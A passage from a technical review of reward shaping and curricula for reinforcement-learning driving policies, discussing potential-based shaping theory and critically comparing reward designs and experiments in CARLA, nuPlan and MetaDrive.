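Setting the final potential to zero restores it. The parked car now scores 100, the crash 99.8 and a successful drive at the same speed 100.1. But these scores are very close together, and a car that crashes on its first step receives 0 − (−100) = 100 from the potential and −1 for the collision, for an immediate reward of +99. The theorem still holds because every other policy eventually collects the same 100, but a learner's estimates don't reflect that early in training.

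### The potential as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what a potential does to a learner. He studied Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a table of Q-values, each an estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state. After each step, the learner moves the relevant estimate by a fraction of its error. With shaping, the error is

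$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Now take a second learner that receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. Its error is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

The two expressions are equal, so the learners make the same corrections whenever they have the same experiences. They also choose actions in the same way if they only compare the estimates within a state, as most common rules do, because adding Φ(s) to every estimate doesn't change which is largest.

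A potential therefore works like a first guess at how good each state is. In the left turn, using minus the distance as the potential amounts to guessing a return of −100 at the start, although the true return always lies between −1 and 1. The learner must correct this guess before it can tell good driving from bad. Wiewiora warns that a poor potential can slow learning for this reason. If the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

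The ideal potential would be the expected return of the best policy from each state. The best action would then have an expected shaped reward of exactly 0 and every worse action a negative one, so the learner would only have to look one step ahead. Designers don't have this function before the task is solved, but they can approximate it. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did so for a grid where each step gave a reward of -1 and a move succeeded 80 percent of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to get roughly the expected number of steps, and used the negative of that as the potential. In a second grid, the agent had to collect flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Reaching the stop line and clearing the oncoming lane could serve as similar subgoals in the left turn.

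Wiewiora's proof that potential-based shaping is equivalent to setting the initial Q-values applies to learners that store those values in a table, but driving policies use neural networks. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence carries over, so treating shaping as a first guess at the Q-values is only a rough guide to how a driving policy will respond.

### Choosing the scale

Even an ideal potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-learning agent the true best return as its potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The agent did not converge within 100,000 steps when all the Q-values started at 1 or at −1, but it did much better when they started at 0. If the Q-values start too high, the agent has to try every action before it can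 tell which is best. If they start too low, the value of the first action it tries can rise above the rest, and the agent sticks with that action.

Müller and Kudenko also derive limits on the size of the potential, so that reaching the goal raises the learner's estimate and ending the drive anywhere else lowers it. For the left turn, with initial estimates of 0, the potential must stay between 0 and 1. A potential equal to minus the distance is far outside this range, which is why a crash on the first step could yield +99.

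Suppose the designer instead uses 0.9 times the fraction of the route completed as the potential. A crash halfway now loses 0.45 on top of the collision penalty, and arriving still earns at least 0.1. But in the second half of the route, driving forward can receive a negative reward. At 10 metres from the goal, a car moving at 5 metres per second receives about −0.004 per step, because discounting takes away more than the progress adds. Standing still is worse, at −0.008, but a learner whose estimates start at 0 will still lower its estimate for driving forward the first time it tries it. Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential gives some rewards with the wrong sign. In this example, raising γ to 0.999 confines the problem to speeds below about 1 metre per second.

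Adding a constant to the potential can correct for unsuitable initial estimates, but it also adds a large reward or penalty to the last step of every drive, because the potential must still be zero at the end. These results come from Q-learning and small control tasks. The sign of a single reward probably matters less with PPO, because PPO updates depend on how the return after an action compares with the predicted return.

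### Potentials that change during training

The early proofs assumed a fixed potential, which prevents a designer from improving it as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed this restriction. If Φₖ is the potential at step k, the hint becomes

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

When the car arrives in a state, the shaping reward adds that state's potential at that moment. When the car leaves, it subtracts the same amount, even if the designer has since revised the potential function, so the terms still cancel. If it added 5 on arrival and used the revised function to subtract 8 on departure, a difference of 3 would remain, and such differences could change the best policy.

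Many algorithms store old experience and learn from it repeatedly, which makes it easy to break the pairing between a step's arrival and departure terms. Bahrpeyma warns against updating the arrival term of a stored step without also updating the departure term. Recomputing both with the newest potential is sound at any given moment, but the learning problem then changes slightly each time the potential is revised, and Devlin and Kudenko's theorem does not cover that case.

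If the potential can change during training, it can be based on the agent's own estimates. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) used as the potential the agent's current estimate of the best return, multiplied by a factor η. They proved that learning converges if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), an upper limit of about 0.005 when γ = 0.99. On 40 Atari games, however, the best overall results came with η near 2, about 400 times that limit. The method may well work at that value, but the proof doesn't cover it. In their game-by-game comparison, they also picked the best of six settings for each game, which biases the comparison in the method's favour.

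A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, can also supply the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave a small model pairs of images from a robot's task and a description of the goal, and had it choose the image closer to success. They trained a network to predict these choices and used its output as the potential, with a maximum of 0.9 and a value of zero at the end of each episode. An earlier method used such a network as the reward itself, so the model's errors could change the goal, whereas errors in a potential should only slow learning.

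This made training faster on simulated robot manipulation, but Müller and Kudenko did not test it on driving. A model might also rate a car in the middle of a junction as close to its goal even when an oncoming truck is about to hit it. By the theorem, that mistake would not change which policy is best, but the car could spend a lot of training time trying unsafe gaps in traffic before learning to avoid them.

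### No promise of faster learning

The theorem concerns the best policy, but a real training run may end with a much worse one. Bahrpeyma found only partial theories of when shaping helps. One, from 2003, counts the decisions between an action and an informative reward, and shows that learning can be much faster when there are few.

The cancellation also limits how much a potential can help. From any state s, the hints over the rest of the drive add up to −Φ(s), whichever action the car takes next. An algorithm that judges actions only by the full return therefore learns nothing new from the hints about which action is better on average. The hints matter for algorithms that rely partly on estimates of future reward, such as Q-learning and most versions of PPO.

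With the plain bonus of 0.01 per metre from the opening example, a car that creeps forward keeps the reward it has collected, whereas a potential that is zero at the end of the episode cancels it. The plain bonus gets the car moving because it changes the ranking of policies, which is also why it can reward a crash.

Shaping rewards can still help a great deal without a guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write shaping rewards for small grid worlds and used PPO to train agents on them. In one task, where an agent has to find a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3 percent without shaping to 97.6 percent after the model revised its reward using results from short training runs. In another, where the agent has to avoid lava, the model's first attempt lowered success from 64 to 38 percent.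 Some of the failed rewards gave so much reward for intermediate steps that the agent could score well without finishing. Potential-based shaping would have kept finishing the task as the best policy, though it might not have produced the same gains.

In self-play, where many cars learn at once, the guarantee is weaker still. Devlin and Kudenko show that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no driver can do better by changing only its own. But traffic can have several equilibria, and shaping can influence which one the cars learn. For example, when two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one, either could go first while the other waits.

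## Shaped and simple driving rewards in experiments

Most driving rewards contain hints that do not come from a potential function. Since 2019, the usual reward in CARLA has been a sum of terms that compare the car's speed, position and heading with desired values, which hand-written rules calculate at every step. Jaeger and colleagues trace this design to *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019). The system in that paper drove from camera images and won a track of the CARLA challenge, a public competition.

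### Desired speed, position and heading

In this reward, the speed term is 1 when the car travels at the desired speed and falls towards 0 as it goes faster or slower. The desired speed is normally 40 kilometres per hour, but it drops towards zero as the car approaches a red light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. The position term is 0 in the middle of the lane and −1 at 2 metres from the middle. If the car strays further, hits something or runs a red light, the drive ends with a reward of −1.

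With only these two terms, the trained cars weaved within their lane. A car 20 centimetres off centre lost only about 0.1 in reward per step, so there was little to gain from driving straight. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore added a penalty for the angle between the car and the lane. In a later comparison, that angle averaged 0.84 degrees with the penalty and 1.39 degrees without it. The choice of actions mattered at least as much, since the average rose to 1.64 degrees when the policy adjusted the previous steering angle instead of choosing a new one.

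Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, used a similar reward for Roach, a policy that they trained with PPO to act as a teacher for camera-based policies. At each step, ten times a second, Roach receives

$$r = 1 - \frac{|v - v_{\text{des}}|}{6} - 0.5\,d - \theta - c$$

where v is the speed in metres per second, v_des is the desired speed (at most 6), d is the distance in metres from the centre of the planned lane, and θ is the heading error in radians. The last term, c, is 0.1 if the steering has just changed noticeably and 0 otherwise. A car that travels at 5 metres per second, half a metre off centre and 3 degrees off course, with steady steering, receives 1 − 0.17 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.53.

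Colliding, running a red light or running a stop sign ends the drive and deducts 1 plus the car's speed. Straying more than 3.5 metres from the planned lane or standing still for 90 seconds also ends the drive but deducts only 1.

None of these terms is a change in potential, so the policy-invariance theorem does not apply to them. A potential of −0.5d would subtract 0.5 when the car moved a metre off centre and, apart from discounting, add it back when the car returned. Roach's reward instead subtracts 0.5 at every step the car spends a metre off centre. Over 20 seconds, this subtracts a total of 100 points, as much as ten seconds of perfect driving earns.

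The speed term can change the best policy too. Suppose a lorry ahead is moving at 3 metres per second on an otherwise empty road. The desired speed falls as the gap closes, so at some distance it matches the lorry's speed, and a car that follows at that distance receives the full reward of 1 per step. Overtaking can't increase this reward, but it lowers the reward while the car is off centre and ends the drive if the car moves more than 3.5 metres from the planned lane. Under this reward, staying behind the lorry is the best policy, even if the trip takes twice as long.

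The rules that set the desired speed are also sometimes wrong. Roach's reward uses the obstacle detector from CARLA's built-in autopilot, which covers a sector of about 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues report that Roach tends to collide after right turns because the detector misses vehicles and pedestrians on the right. On multi-lane roads, Roach slows down for cars in neighbouring lanes because the detector counted them as obstacles during training. Zhang and colleagues say the speed term helped training substantially, but they recommend a better detector or a reward that doesn't need one.

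### Waiting at a green light

After about 2 million training steps, some Roach policies started waiting through green lights for the next red one. The waiting car receives a reward of 1 per step while the light is red and none while it is green.

A car that still drives badly can get a higher return by waiting at a traffic light than by driving. Suppose the light is green for 10 seconds and then red for 30, since Toromanoff and colleagues observed that lights in their simulations were green about a quarter of the time. With Roach's discount factor of 0.99, a car that never leaves has a return of about 35, counted from the moment the light turns green. A car that drives perfectly at full speed has a return of 100. But a beginner that averages a reward of 0.53 per step has a lower return than the waiting car if its risk of crashing is above about 4 percent per second. The 90-second limit on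 standing still does little to discourage waiting, because discounting shrinks a penalty 90 seconds away to about a ten-thousandth of its size.

Waiting is therefore a local optimum, a policy that small changes make worse even though a very different policy would be better. Many of the training runs eventually escaped it, but one fully trained policy still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light and sped up again afterwards, presumably because slowing down made it more likely to catch the next red.

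### Early comparisons of dense and sparse rewards

To test how much the speed hint helped, Toromanoff and colleagues held the desired speed constant. The car then had to learn to brake only from the drives that ended badly. It obeyed only 31 percent of traffic lights, compared with about 98 percent under the usual reward. A car that ignored the lights would have scored about 25 percent. It avoided 42 percent of pedestrians, compared with about 82 percent under the usual reward.

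This is weaker evidence for hints than it looks, because the experiment compares a helpful hint with a misleading one and includes no version without a speed target. The constant desired speed is misleading because when a car stops at a red light, its speed reward falls from 1 to 0 and stays there for the whole red phase. Toromanoff and colleagues also appear to have trained each version only once, since a single run took more than a week.

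*CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* (Osiński, Miłoś and colleagues, 2020) compared dense and sparse rewards more directly. It recreated more than 60,000 lane changes and roundabout crossings in CARLA from recordings of real traffic, with the other vehicles repeating their recorded movements. The sparse reward was +1 for success and −1 for failure, which included collisions and running out of time. The dense reward added 0.1 for each tenth of the way to the target lane or around the roundabout. A third version kept these progress rewards but dropped the −1 for failure. The table gives success rates on scenarios not used in training.

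| Reward | Lane changes | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 82.8% | 91.4% |
| Sparse | 74.1% | 82.9% |
| Dense, no failure penalty | 70.7% | 75.7% |

In the lane-change training scenarios, policies with the sparse reward took longer to learn but seemed to reach the same success rate, so the dense reward's advantage appeared mainly in unfamiliar situations. That advantage may be smaller than it looks. The comparison has no error bars, and elsewhere Osiński and colleagues report that policies with the dense reward averaged 78.7 percent on lane changes and 86.2 percent on roundabouts over three runs, with standard deviations of about 3 and 4 points. By those averages, the dense reward leads the sparse one by only about 5 and 3 points, which could be due to chance.

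The weak results without a failure penalty are less surprising, because dropping the penalty changes the goal. A car that crashes nine-tenths of the way around the roundabout then ends with a reward of 0.9 instead of −0.1. Even the full dense reward gives that crash a higher score than running out of time at the entrance, which gets −1, while the sparse reward scores the two equally. Osiński and colleagues also noticed that their policies drove much faster than the recorded drivers, possibly because no reward term covered comfort or traffic rules.

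### One reward for progress

Jaeger and colleagues wanted a reward without desired speeds or other rules about how to drive. For CaRL, their 2025 system, they used

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes during step t. The factors p lie between 0 and 1 and reduce this reward while the car breaks a soft rule. T is a penalty on the last step if the drive ends in a collision or a red-light violation.

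Six events end the drive: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and failing to move for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 for the collision and the red light and 0 for the other four. The main penalty in each case is the progress that the car can no longer make.

The soft rules work as follows:

| Soft rule | Factor p |
|---|---|
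| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Distance from the lane centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being on course for a collision within a second | 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Exceeding some of six comfort limits | Between 0.5 and 0.92 for the next 500 steps |

For example, a car travelling at 5 metres per second covers half a metre per step. That is 0.05 percent of a 1-kilometre route, so the car receives 0.05 points. If it drives 4 kilometres per hour above the limit, it receives half of that. After a near miss, it loses half of its reward for the next 50 seconds, so cutting in front of another car reduces its reward long after the manoeuvre ends.

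CaRL's reward is simple but not sparse, because the car receives some reward at almost every step while it moves. Unlike in Roach, a stationary car receives nothing, even at a red light. The whole route is worth at most 100 points, so the car can't collect reward forever by waiting.

Jaeger and colleagues' reward still includes some hints about how to drive, which Knox and colleagues would classify as shaping. One is a penalty for leaving the lane centre. Jaeger and colleagues kept it because cars trained without it treated the whole road surface as one space and drove unnaturally.

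### Larger mini-batches

PPO divides its collected experience into mini-batches and updates the neural network once for each. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with both rewards and two mini-batch sizes. They tested the policies on 36 CARLA routes, each 1 to 2 kilometres long with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the driving score over five training runs.

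| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 | Mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batches, the cars trained on Roach's reward stayed parked on many routes. One possible reason is that the reward can score poor driving below parking. For example, when the desired speed is 6 metres per second, a beginner might drive at 3, a metre off centre and 17 degrees off course, with jerky steering. At each step it earns 0.5 for speed and loses 0.5 for position, 0.3 for heading and 0.1 for jerky steering, which totals −0.4. A car parked straight in the middle of the lane receives 0. The beginner has to get much better at steering before driving earns more than parking, and it can't practise steering while parked.

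Under CaRL's reward, the same beginner covers 0.03 percent of a 1-kilometre route per step. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, the penalty for being off centre reduces the reward for this to about 0.013 points, which is still more than the parked car gets. Any forward movement in the lane is rewarded, even if the car drives badly. A crash subtracts an extra point, which the car regains in 10 metres of clean driving on that route.

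Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches average out more of the randomness in each update, and that this randomness can help a policy escape a local optimum. Their experiment doesn't establish this. They enlarged the mini-batches by collecting four times as much experience before each round of updates. If all the runs used the same 10 million steps, which seems likely, this cut the number of updates from about 156,000 to 39,000. By the end of training, the cars with Roach's reward had started to accelerate but couldn't yet steer, so they might have learned to drive with more time. CaRL's reward still worked with the same reduction, though, and its scores also varied less from run to run.

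With each reward at its better mini-batch size, CaRL scored 38 and Roach scored 34, a difference well within the variation between runs. The simple reward had little advantage in driving quality at this amount of training. Its benefit was that it worked with large mini-batches, which make it practical to collect experience from many simulators at once.

### Scaling to 300 million steps

Jaeger and colleagues then ran 128 simulators in parallel and trained on 300 million steps, with mini-batches of 16,384. This took a week on a server with eight GPUs. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. The longer run used 30 times as much experience but less than twice as many updates, because each mini-batch was 16 times as large.

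The starting score of 31 is lower than the earlier 38 because of two changes to what the car could see. Its view ahead was extended from Roach's 30 metres, which is too short for traffic moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour, to 78 metres. The planned lane was also no longer shown outside junctions, so that the policy could choose its own. With 10 million training steps, these changes lowered the driving score, but the longer view was necessary to get above 50 with more training.

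| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

All five planners receive the true positions of other road users from the simulator, so the results don't include perception errors. CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach reflects other differences as well as the reward. Roach scored 22 with its original training settings, but 34 after Jaeger and colleagues replaced them with settings developed for Atari games. CaRL also had 30 times as much experience and a wider view. The score of 7 for Think2Drive comes from a reimplementation, because its developers have not released the code and left several settings out of their paper.

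The rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, still had the highest score. CaRL collided with other vehicles twice as often and drove 31 percent faster on average, at 16.4 kilometres per hour. PDM-Lite has an unusual advantage, because it reads from the simulator which dangerous situation is coming and applies rules written for that situation. This works for the small number of situations in the test, but the information is not available on a real road.

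CaRL mostly failed in two ways. When another car ran a red light, CaRL often accelerated too slowly to get out of the way and the other car hit it from behind, which CARLA counts as CaRL's fault. It also missed turns, especially motorway exits. This was a side effect of hiding the planned lane between junctions, which had reduced collisions during lane changes. The only penalty in the reward for missing an exit is the loss of the remaining route.

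### The right optimum and the wrong ranking

Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that maximising it also maximises the driving score. A car that completes the route without breaking any rule receives 100 points, and no other behaviour receives more. However, the reward may not rank imperfect drives sensibly.

A car that drives faultlessly for half the route and then crashes receives 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a car that never leaves its parking place receives 0. This reward therefore fails the preference test as badly as the older ones did. It fails because RC_t is a percentage, so a collision penalty of 1 equals 1 percent of the route. If the whole route were worth 1 point instead of 100, the car that crashes would receive 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the parked car would rank higher.

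The same problem affects comparisons between whole policies. Suppose one policy always crashes halfway, while another completes 40 percent of its trips and never sets off on the rest. The first averages 49 points and the second 40, but passengers would choose the second. A perfect policy would beat both, but a trained policy with a driving score of 64 is far from perfect, and the way the reward ranks flawed policies affects which mistakes training removes first. If no policy can avoid every collision, for instance because other drivers run red lights, even the policy with the highest achievable reward may not be the one passengers would choose.

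The driving score has the same flaw. A car that collides halfway along the route and never moves again scores 50 × 0.6 = 30 if the collision is its only infraction, while a parked car scores 0. Because the reward was matched to the benchmark, it also favors crashing over staying parked.

Discounting makes this worse because it limits the value of future progress. At CaRL's average speed on a 1-kilometre route, the car earns about 0.046 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, all of its future progress is worth only about 4.6 points, however much of the route remains. A collision therefore loses the car about 5.6 points, and waiting ten seconds loses it about 2.9. If entering a gap at once would save those ten seconds, going would have the higher expected return at any collision risk below about 52 percent. The trained policy rarely has to take such risks, since it can usually avoid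 a collision by losing much less time. But when the car does have to choose between safety and a long wait, the reward favours taking too much risk.

A larger T would rank the crash halfway below the parked car, but it would have to be more than 50. An agent that crashed after 20 metres early in training would then receive less than −48, so T would probably have to start low and rise during training, as Knox and colleagues propose. Jaeger and colleagues kept T at 1.

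Their version of the reward for nuPlan happens to rank the two drives correctly. nuPlan's 15-second simulations continue after the car has finished its route, and policies trained only on progress drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a bonus for every step before the drive ends. Progress is now worth up to 40 points, and lasting the full 15 seconds is worth 60. A car that crashes halfway through both the route and the 15 seconds gets about 49.6 points, whereas a parked car that nobody hits gets 60.

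### When dense hints still help

With small mini-batches, Roach's reward scored 13 points higher than CaRL's, so detailed hints helped when the training method was less suitable. This is a weak argument for hints in CARLA today, because larger mini-batches took about as much compute and did slightly better with the simple reward. This result may explain why earlier researchers found simple rewards inadequate in traffic, since most of them probably never tried the settings under which such a reward works.

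Hints could matter more for learning algorithms other than PPO, which Jaeger and colleagues chose partly because it learns from sums of actual rewards. Q-learning relies more on the learner's own predictions from one step to the next, so it may have more trouble using a reward with little local guidance, though Jaeger and colleagues did not test this. Toromanoff and colleagues trained a form of Q-learning on camera images, and their 20 million steps took more than a week on one GPU. At that pace, 300 million steps would take over three months. A designer who can't collect that much experience has good reason to accept some bias for faster learning.

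Li and colleagues describe a target speed as a usual part of rewards for following a car or keeping to a lane, but common use doesn't show that target speeds lead to better driving than a dense reward for progress.

Jaeger and colleagues returned to a weighted sum to get the best score on nuPlan. They added terms for progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, weighted as in the benchmark, and the score in replayed traffic rose from 91.3 to 93.9. Some of the gain may come from training on a billion steps instead of 500 million. In preliminary CARLA experiments, the same kind of reward made driving worse, because a parked car satisfies the terms for time to collision, speed limit and comfort. In nuPlan, the car starts each simulation at the speed of the human driver in the recording, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. The policy therefore has to drive from the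 first step, so training doesn't get stuck on a policy that stays parked.

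## Curricula set by a designer

A curriculum deliberately uses starting conditions such as nuPlan's. It begins with drives that an untrained policy can sometimes complete and moves on to harder ones as the policy improves. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025) notes that most driving curricula are manual, with separate stages based on an expert's idea of difficulty.

A curriculum can help a lot when the reward is sparse. In *Navigating in a Simulated Environment*, a 2018 master's thesis, an agent had to navigate a simulated space with only a sparse reward. PPO did not solve the task in the time allowed, but it reached a 99 percent success rate when trained on a series of increasingly difficult lessons. The task did not involve road traffic, and the results in driving are much less clear.

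### Stages and promotion for the left turn

The designer first chooses what to change between stages, which can be anything the simulator controls. Gutiérrez-Moreno, Barea and colleagues used a curriculum to train a policy for intersections in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Driving at Intersections in CARLA Simulator*. For merging into traffic, they changed the simulator itself in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Stack* (2024). They trained the policy in SUMO, a lightweight traffic simulator, then refined it in a CARLA copy of the real location before validating it on real roads.

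The designer also needs a rule for moving on. The simplest is a fixed number of episodes (drives from start to finish), but a slow learner then moves on too early and a fast one wastes time. The alternative is to promote the policy when it reaches a stated level of performance. A curriculum for the left turn might look like this:

| Stage | Oncoming traffic | Starting point | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
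| 1 | None | 10 metres from the goal, moved back in steps to 100 | 90% success over 200 drives from 100 metres |
| 2 | One car at 5 metres per second | 100 metres from the goal | 90% success over 200 drives |
| 3 | A dense stream at 14 metres per second | 100 metres from the goal | None: training continues to the end |

The first stage moves the starting point as well as emptying the road, because an untrained policy can still steer off an empty road. If removing the other cars raises its chance of getting through each second from the 70 percent assumed earlier to 80 percent, it still lasts the full 20 seconds in only about one of every 87 drives.

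The number of drives in each check also matters. A policy with a true success rate of 85 percent passes a 90 percent threshold about 3 percent of the time if the check covers 200 drives, but 40 percent of the time if it covers only 20. Frequent checks also make a lucky pass more likely. The 90 percent threshold is only for promotion between stages. Training in the last stage has to continue until the success rate is well above 90 percent, because a car that fails one left turn in ten is far from ready for a real junction.

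*Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Vehicles*, a student preprint by Chen, Chang and Lebryk, uses a promotion rule based on reward. To pass a level, the agent's average reward over recent episodes had to exceed its result on the previous level by a set margin. If it failed, it trained for longer before the next check, and after a fixed number of failures it moved on anyway. The limit on failures is important because the rule requires more reward in denser traffic, where even a perfect driver may have to go slower and earn less. A success rate avoids this problem because it means the same thing at every level.

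### Changing the traffic or changing the reward

All three stages for the left turn use the same reward. A policy that can see the oncoming cars could in principle drive well in every stage, by turning without stopping when the road is empty and waiting for a gap when traffic is dense. What it needs to learn in the third stage is therefore compatible with what was right in the first.

Other curricula change the reward from stage to stage, and then the best action in the very same situation can change. Take the earlier choice between entering a gap at once, with a probability p of a collision, and waiting ten seconds for a safe one. If a collision costs C instead of 1, going now has the higher expected return whenever

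$$(1-p)\,\gamma^{80} - p\,C\,\gamma^{20} > \gamma^{180}$$

With γ = 0.99, the highest acceptable risk falls as the penalty rises:

| Collision penalty C | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.34% |
| 1,000 | 0.035% |

A gap with a 1 percent risk of collision is worth taking when the collision penalty is 10 but not when it is 100. No policy can be best under both rewards, so a car trained with the lower penalty has to unlearn part of its policy when the penalty rises.

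This is the kind of schedule that Knox and colleagues propose for collision penalties. They treat it as temporary reward shaping. If C is the true penalty and C_k the smaller one in stage k, the reward in that stage is

$$r_k = r_{\text{true}} + (C - C_k)\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{collision}}$$

where the last factor is 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise. The added term refunds part of the true penalty. It isn't potential-based, so during the early stages the best policy may well be one that takes too many risks. Once C_k reaches C, the refund is zero and the car trains on the true reward. Knox and colleagues conclude that the schedule achieves policy invariance once the shaping ends.

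That guarantee covers the objective of the last stage, but the policy still has to learn to meet it. Suppose the true collision penalty is 100 and the previous stage used 10, so the car learned to take gaps with a 1 percent risk of collision. A batch of drives with 50 such gaps has a 60 percent chance of containing no collisions. Going will then look better than waiting, and the update will tend to strengthen the old habit. Collisions happen about once per hundred gaps, so the evidence against the habit comes only from the other batches, and PPO limits how far any one batch can move the policy. The designer may see the average return level off and stop training while the car still drives as if the penalty were 10.

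The last stage must therefore be long enough to include many of the events whose penalty has changed. This gets harder as the policy improves, because the car then rarely crashes. A designer could check whether the stage was long enough by comparing the measured risk of the gaps that the final policy accepts with the risk that the true penalty allows.

### CARLA in five stages

The clearest driving example with a fixed reward comes from Anzalone, Barra and Nappi (2021), in *Reinforced Curriculum Learning for Autonomous Driving*, and a longer paper, Anzalone, Barra and colleagues (2022), in *An End-to-End Curriculum Learning Approach for Autonomous Driving Scenarios*. They trained a policy with PPO to drive from three camera images and some information about the road, the vehicle and the route. All the training took place in one CARLA town, in five stages:

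1. The car starts from one of 10 locations, with no other road users.
2. There are 50 starting locations and up to 50 pedestrians.
3. The car can start anywhere, the weather varies, and there are 50 other vehicles.
4. The traffic stays the same, but the training adds noise, blur and colour changes to the camera images.
5. The town holds 100 vehicles and 200 pedestrians.

Each stage lasted 500 episodes of 512 steps, regardless of what the policy had learned. The reward grew with speed in the direction of the route and penalised collisions and speeding. The baseline was a "standard" agent with the same network but no curriculum. The table gives the 2021 results for the training town and the average over all the test towns.

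| Measure | Curriculum, training town | Standard, training town | Curriculum, all towns | Standard, all towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 88% | 70% | 64% | 63% |
| Speed (km/h) | 8.13 | 8.30 | 8.5 | 8.65 |
| Total reward | 2,157 | 1,996 | 2,025 | 1,944 |

On average across the towns, the curriculum raised the reward by 4 percent and barely changed collisions or speed. In the training town it raised the reward by 8 percent, but the car collided more often. Anzalone and colleagues call the staged procedure competitive with plain reinforcement learning or even better, but these numbers support that claim only if reward is the measure. They also acknowledge that their agent had trouble recognising obstacles and coordinating the accelerator and brake.

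Both agents probably needed far more training. The whole curriculum lasted 1.28 million steps, whereas CaRL later trained on 300 million. Neither agent learned to avoid obstacles, so comparing them shows little about what a curriculum does for a competent driver.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the order of the stages. Anzalone and colleagues describe the standard agent only as the same agent without the curriculum. If it trained in the final stage's dense traffic throughout, the two agents saw different scenarios as well as a different order. To test the effect of order, both agents would have to train on the same scenarios in the same amounts, with one agent seeing them in random order.

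### Road layouts, weather and the order of stages

The road and the weather can also change between stages. Ozturk and colleagues (2021) studied curricula for such conditions in *Investigating Value of Curriculum Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, because good performance on complex roads and in bad weather otherwise takes exhaustive tuning and a lot of computing time.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of stage order using PPO in MetaDrive, another driving simulator, with traffic densities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the easy, medium and hard stages. They report that hard-medium-easy and medium-easy-hard both did consistently worse than easy-medium-hard. The hard-medium-easy order is a poor test, because the agent trains on the hard stage first and so has the longest time to forget it. The medium-easy-hard order is more informative, since it ends with the same stage as the standard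 order.

Their main experiment gave every agent 300,000 steps, so the time spent on easy traffic counted against the curriculum. The agent with 100,000 steps at each level ended with an average reward of 1.22 per step in hard traffic, compared with 0.60 for an agent that had trained only there. The curriculum also saved computing time, because the simulator runs faster with fewer cars. (The preprint puts the saving at 60 percent, but the step speeds it reports imply something between 23 and 38 percent.)

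The advantage did not carry over to an unfamiliar map. In separate runs there, the total reward in hard traffic was 37.9 with the curriculum and 38.1 without it. In medium traffic, it was 36.9 with the curriculum and 45.0 without it. The agent never learned to reach its destination in the hard setting. It got closer than before, then either failed to brake for another vehicle or swerved off the road to avoid one. Since the reward partly depends on speed, a higher reward per step may also mean that the car drove faster before the same kind of crash. This is a small, unreviewed study, so I give more weight to its failures, which resemble those in CARLA, than to the size of its gains.

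### CuRLA: new traffic and a new penalty together

*CuRLA* (Uppuluri, Patel and colleagues, 2025) changed the traffic and the reward at the same time. The car drove laps in a CARLA town for 3,500 episodes. For the first 1,500, the road was empty and the reward was the product of three terms, for heading, lane position and speed. After that, the road had traffic and the reward included a collision penalty that grew with the force of the impact, up to a maximum of 1.

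They compared three agents:

| Agent | Traffic | Collision penalty | Speed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuRLA | After 1,500 episodes | After 1,500 episodes | New |
| One-Fold CL | From the start | After 1,500 episodes | New |
| SCA | From the start | None | Old |

The old speed term gave the full reward at any speed between 15 and 60 kilometres per hour. Uppuluri and colleagues argue that this encouraged slow driving, because the car can steer more accurately at 15. They intended their new term to keep rising with speed up to 60.

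In training, CuRLA averaged 22 kilometres per hour, One-Fold CL 20 and SCA 14. In the evaluation drives, these speeds fell to 6, 5 and 4. CuRLA and SCA completed about 1.5 laps in training and 0.3 in evaluation, while One-Fold CL completed about 1.25 and 0.25.

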